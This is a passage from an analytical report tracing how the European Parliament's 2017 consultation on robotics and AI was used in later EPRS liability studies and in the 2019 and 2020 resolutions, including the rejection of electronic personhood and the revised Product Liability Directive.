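The slides contain nothing on legal status for robots, compulsory insurance, a compensation fund or an agency. They show that nine in ten respondents wanted regulation, but not that most of those who answered the question on legal status opposed it.

In a post two days after the launch, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) promised results for the autumn. McCarthy Tétrault dates their public release to 6 October. Parliament put them online as a PowerPoint file. The results the firm lists from it follow the July slides point by point, so Parliament seems to have added nothing on the specialised questions since July.

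The Commission replied to the 2017 resolution on 16 May, while the consultation was still open. According to Martens and Garrez, it agreed that robots could make it hard to prove a defect or to decide which company was liable, and it promised to assess whether legislation was necessary. McCarthy Tétrault reports that the Commission was also awaiting the results of Parliament's consultation and planned to hold one of its own. Neither account covers what the Commission did with the results.

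The written summary followed on 8 December. Martens and Garrez use its findings on liability rules, insurance and legal status, which were not in the slides.

They also take from it figures that may be mistaken. They give 51% and 30% for concern about liability, but in the July slides those percentages are for values and principles. If someone copied the wrong row, the change in the liability figures since July is not evidence of which respondents the study's other figures describe.

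### The assessment of driverless cars

EPRS first used the consultation in *A common EU approach to liability rules and insurance* (Evas, 2018), a February 2018 study of whether the EU should act on civil liability for autonomous vehicles and what it would gain. Evas found that the existing system, which combines compulsory motor insurance with the Product Liability Directive, generally worked well and could in principle cope with driverless cars. But she found that it dealt poorly with four kinds of risk that these cars would make more common: failures of the operating software, network failures, hacking, and harm from programming choices.

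Evas compared four options for the EU: leaving the law alone, reforming the Product Liability Directive, reforming the Motor Insurance Directive, or passing a new law with a no-fault insurance scheme, under which victims could claim without first showing who was to blame. Evas preferred the new law after judging the options on seven criteria, including legal certainty, consumer protection, political acceptance and the effect on innovation.

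The economic case was weaker than the legal one. Evas estimated that having driverless cars five years early would be worth about €148 billion, but nobody knew how much sooner a liability law would bring them. A library record of the European Parliamentary Research Service's study (2018) describes the attempt to quantify the benefit of EU action as difficult and inconclusive.

Evas's summary lists the consultation among the study's sources, alongside two commissioned expert studies and public statistics, but attributes no finding to it. Opinion data would have been most relevant to the criterion of political acceptance, but Evas's stated reason for preferring a new law was that it could best close the gaps identified in the comparative legal analysis. The answers on vehicles in the July slides would not have helped much with that choice, because respondents had rated how important EU action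 on vehicles was, which does not show whether the EU should amend a directive or write a new law.

### The 2019 study and its four options

One of the consultation's stated aims was to supply data for a cost of non-Europe study. In July 2017 Evas expected the study in 2018, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) published it in June 2019. The study covered only liability and insurance, and it left out self-driving cars because of the earlier assessment. When EPRS (2019) presented the study that August, it described it as prepared for JURI "in support of" the 2017 resolution, so JURI had already taken a position when it commissioned the research.

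Martens and Garrez wrote the legal analysis, and Cambridge Econometrics modelled the economic effects. The study's account of its methods lists legislation, academic literature, policy papers, statistics and a separate questionnaire about national law, but not the consultation. The answers do appear in the legal analysis, as background on recent EU initiatives, and in a table that EPRS itself wrote for the opening pages. In that table EPRS rated four options on four criteria:

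| Criterion | No change | Amend the Product Liability Directive | Electronic personhood | New EU framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal feasibility | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Effectiveness and efficiency | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Proportionality | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Political feasibility | Low | Medium | Low | High |

EPRS cited the consultation only under political feasibility, which it defined as whether an option could win the political support needed to be adopted as law or implemented. In the EU, that support has to come from members of Parliament and national governments. Voters' opinions may influence them, but the consultation did not ask how members or governments would vote.

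### The evidence against electronic personhood

EPRS gave two reasons for the low political rating of electronic personhood: 60% of respondents opposed a specific legal status, and 285 people had signed an open letter to the Commission.

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote the letter in March 2018. By 8 June it had 257 signatories, including experts in AI, robotics, ethics and law, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog. Nevejans rejected the premise that no human could be held liable for what a self-learning robot does, and blamed science fiction for that premise. She also argued that if lawmakers modelled a robot's legal personality on a human's, the robot might acquire rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.

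Nevejans knew the proposal well, having written *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study that JURI commissioned while it was working on the Delvaux report. The letter is good evidence that informed opposition existed. But only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so the 285 signatures cannot show what share of experts was opposed. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret, because the number of people behind it is unknown.

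Electronic personhood would have ranked last even without either piece of evidence. EPRS could not find a suitable legal basis for it in the EU treaties, and thought that the power to decide who counts as a person belonged in principle to the member states. At the Utrecht seminar described in the RENFORCE post, the legal scholar Sybe de Vries had also questioned whether the EU had the power to do this. EPRS added that manufacturers might use the new legal persons to avoid liability, and that criminals might use them to launder money or commit tax fraud.

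### From "regulate" to a new liability law

The high political rating for a new EU framework depends entirely on the consultation. EPRS reasoned as follows:

1. 90% of individual respondents considered it necessary to regulate developments in robotics and AI.
2. Of those, 96% preferred action at EU or international level.
3. A new EU framework for liability and insurance therefore has significant support.

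EPRS reported both percentages correctly, but they do not establish its conclusion. The broad question covered rules of any kind, so a yes was not necessarily a vote for new liability rules or a separate law. Amending the Product Liability Directive, which is EU law, also counts as regulation at EU level. The figures would have been the same if all of the roughly 224 people who chose joint regulation had wanted only an amended directive.

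EPRS nevertheless gave amending the directive only a medium rating. It explained that producers, insurers and consumers all acknowledged that the directive might become hard to apply to new technologies and needed revision. Their agreement seems like a reason for a high rating, and it is at least more specific than a general wish for regulation.

Other consultation results were more relevant to the choice between amending the directive and adopting a new law. Respondents were divided on the existing liability rules, and those who wanted only some modifications were presumably closer to supporting an amended directive. Stakeholders also saw no need for compulsory insurance, whereas EPRS listed the possibility of including insurance rules as an advantage of a new framework. Martens and Garrez report both results in the same study, ten pages after the table. EPRS used the consultation's results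 against electronic personhood and in favour of regulation in general, but did not use those that would have complicated the case for a new framework.

Correcting the amended directive's political rating to high would probably not change the order of the options. EPRS did not add up its ratings, but if high counts as three points, medium as two and low as one, the new framework scores 11 and the amended directive 9, or 10 after the correction. Without the political ratings, the new framework would still lead by 8 to 7.

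EPRS's legal arguments put a new law ahead of amending the Product Liability Directive. A new law could divide robots and AI into groups, each with its own liability rules, while amendments would have to fit the directive's existing provisions and might soon be out of date. A new law could also leave out parts of the directive that EPRS thought unsuitable, such as the development risk clause, which lets a producer escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, and the €500 threshold, below which damage to property is not covered. Several member states had begun to introduce their own rules, and EPRS wanted the EU to act before national laws diverged further.

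These arguments vary in strength. For instance, the EU could remove the threshold by amending the directive, so the threshold is hardly a reason for a separate law.

The economic modelling doesn't show which option is better, because it compares harmonised EU rules with continued national differences, and either option would bring some harmonisation. The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. EU GDP in 2030 would be 0.04% higher if harmonised rules led only to more research and development, but 0.11% lower if businesses adopted robots and AI faster without additional investment. EPRS put the 0.04% figure in its summary, though it also described the overall effect as highly uncertain.

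### Parliament's resolutions of 2019 and 2020

In February 2019, before the study appeared, Parliament adopted another long resolution on the subject, *A comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*, by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions. The industry committee drafted it, but JURI contributed an opinion. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists Delvaux as the member responsible for that opinion.

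The resolution has 193 paragraphs and does not cite the consultation. For evidence of public attitudes, members cited Special Eurobarometer 460, from which they concluded that Europeans still felt uncomfortable with robots in everyday healthcare. They regretted that the Commission had not proposed a law on liability. They also asked the Commission and the member states to consider a European regulatory agency for AI, which would investigate suspected violations of rights and approve or reject certain high-risk uses. They offered no evidence that the public wanted this agency, which would have had far more power than the mainly advisory one in the Delvaux report.

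In October 2020 Parliament adopted two resolutions drafted by JURI, one on the ethics of AI and one on civil liability. The ethics text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), refers in its citations and recitals to the 2017 and 2019 resolutions and to several research papers, but not to the consultation. JURI wanted each member state to designate a supervisory authority. It asked the Commission to find "an appropriate solution" for coordinating these authorities, but did not specify which EU body would be in charge.

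The consultation would have been most relevant to the civil liability resolution. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) lists the documents that members took into account, including the 2017 resolution and Nevejans's 2016 study, but not the consultation or the 2019 cost of non-Europe study. It also lists a newer EPRS study. *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI* reports that study's estimate that EU action on liability could add €54.8 billion to the EU economy by 2030. The consultation may have had some influence through the newer study or through members' own knowledge of the consultation, but the resolution contains no sign of this.

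Members' decisions only partly matched the consultation's results. They considered it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality, which was also the majority view in 2017. They argued that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, so the law can hold those people liable. Unlike the stakeholders in the December summary, they wanted insurance to be compulsory for operators of high-risk AI. They also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme, but this differed somewhat from the fund in the Delvaux report, which would have relied partly on contributions from manufacturers, owners and users.

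Members also wanted both of the options that EPRS had ranked highest. They called for a revised Product Liability Directive for claims against producers and a new regulation for claims against operators, with strict liability where the risk was high. They voted 626 to 25 in favour (European Parliament, 2020), a much wider margin than in 2017. In the recitals, members called for "a broad public debate" on liability for AI. Evas had used almost the same words to announce the 2017 consultation, but members did not mention that this debate had taken place.

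### What became of the proposals

The Commission later held its own public consultation. *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2022) is the reply from FFI, a Finnish financial industry association. The consultation form had one section on the Product Liability Directive and another on damage caused by AI, and respondents could answer either or both, so they could support one reform without the other. The broad question Parliament asked in 2017 had not allowed this.

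On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (European Commission, 2022) describes the directive's purpose as adapting the rules on non-contractual liability to AI. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and in July of that year JURI was still looking for a replacement. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study the committee requested, recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each.

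The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It covers software, including AI, and no longer has the €500 threshold. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. On liability, the EU has therefore ended up for now with the option that EPRS ranked second.

The EU did not create a separate agency for robotics and AI. Since 2024 the Commission has had an internal AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act. As of December 2026, no EU law gives a robot or an AI system legal personality.
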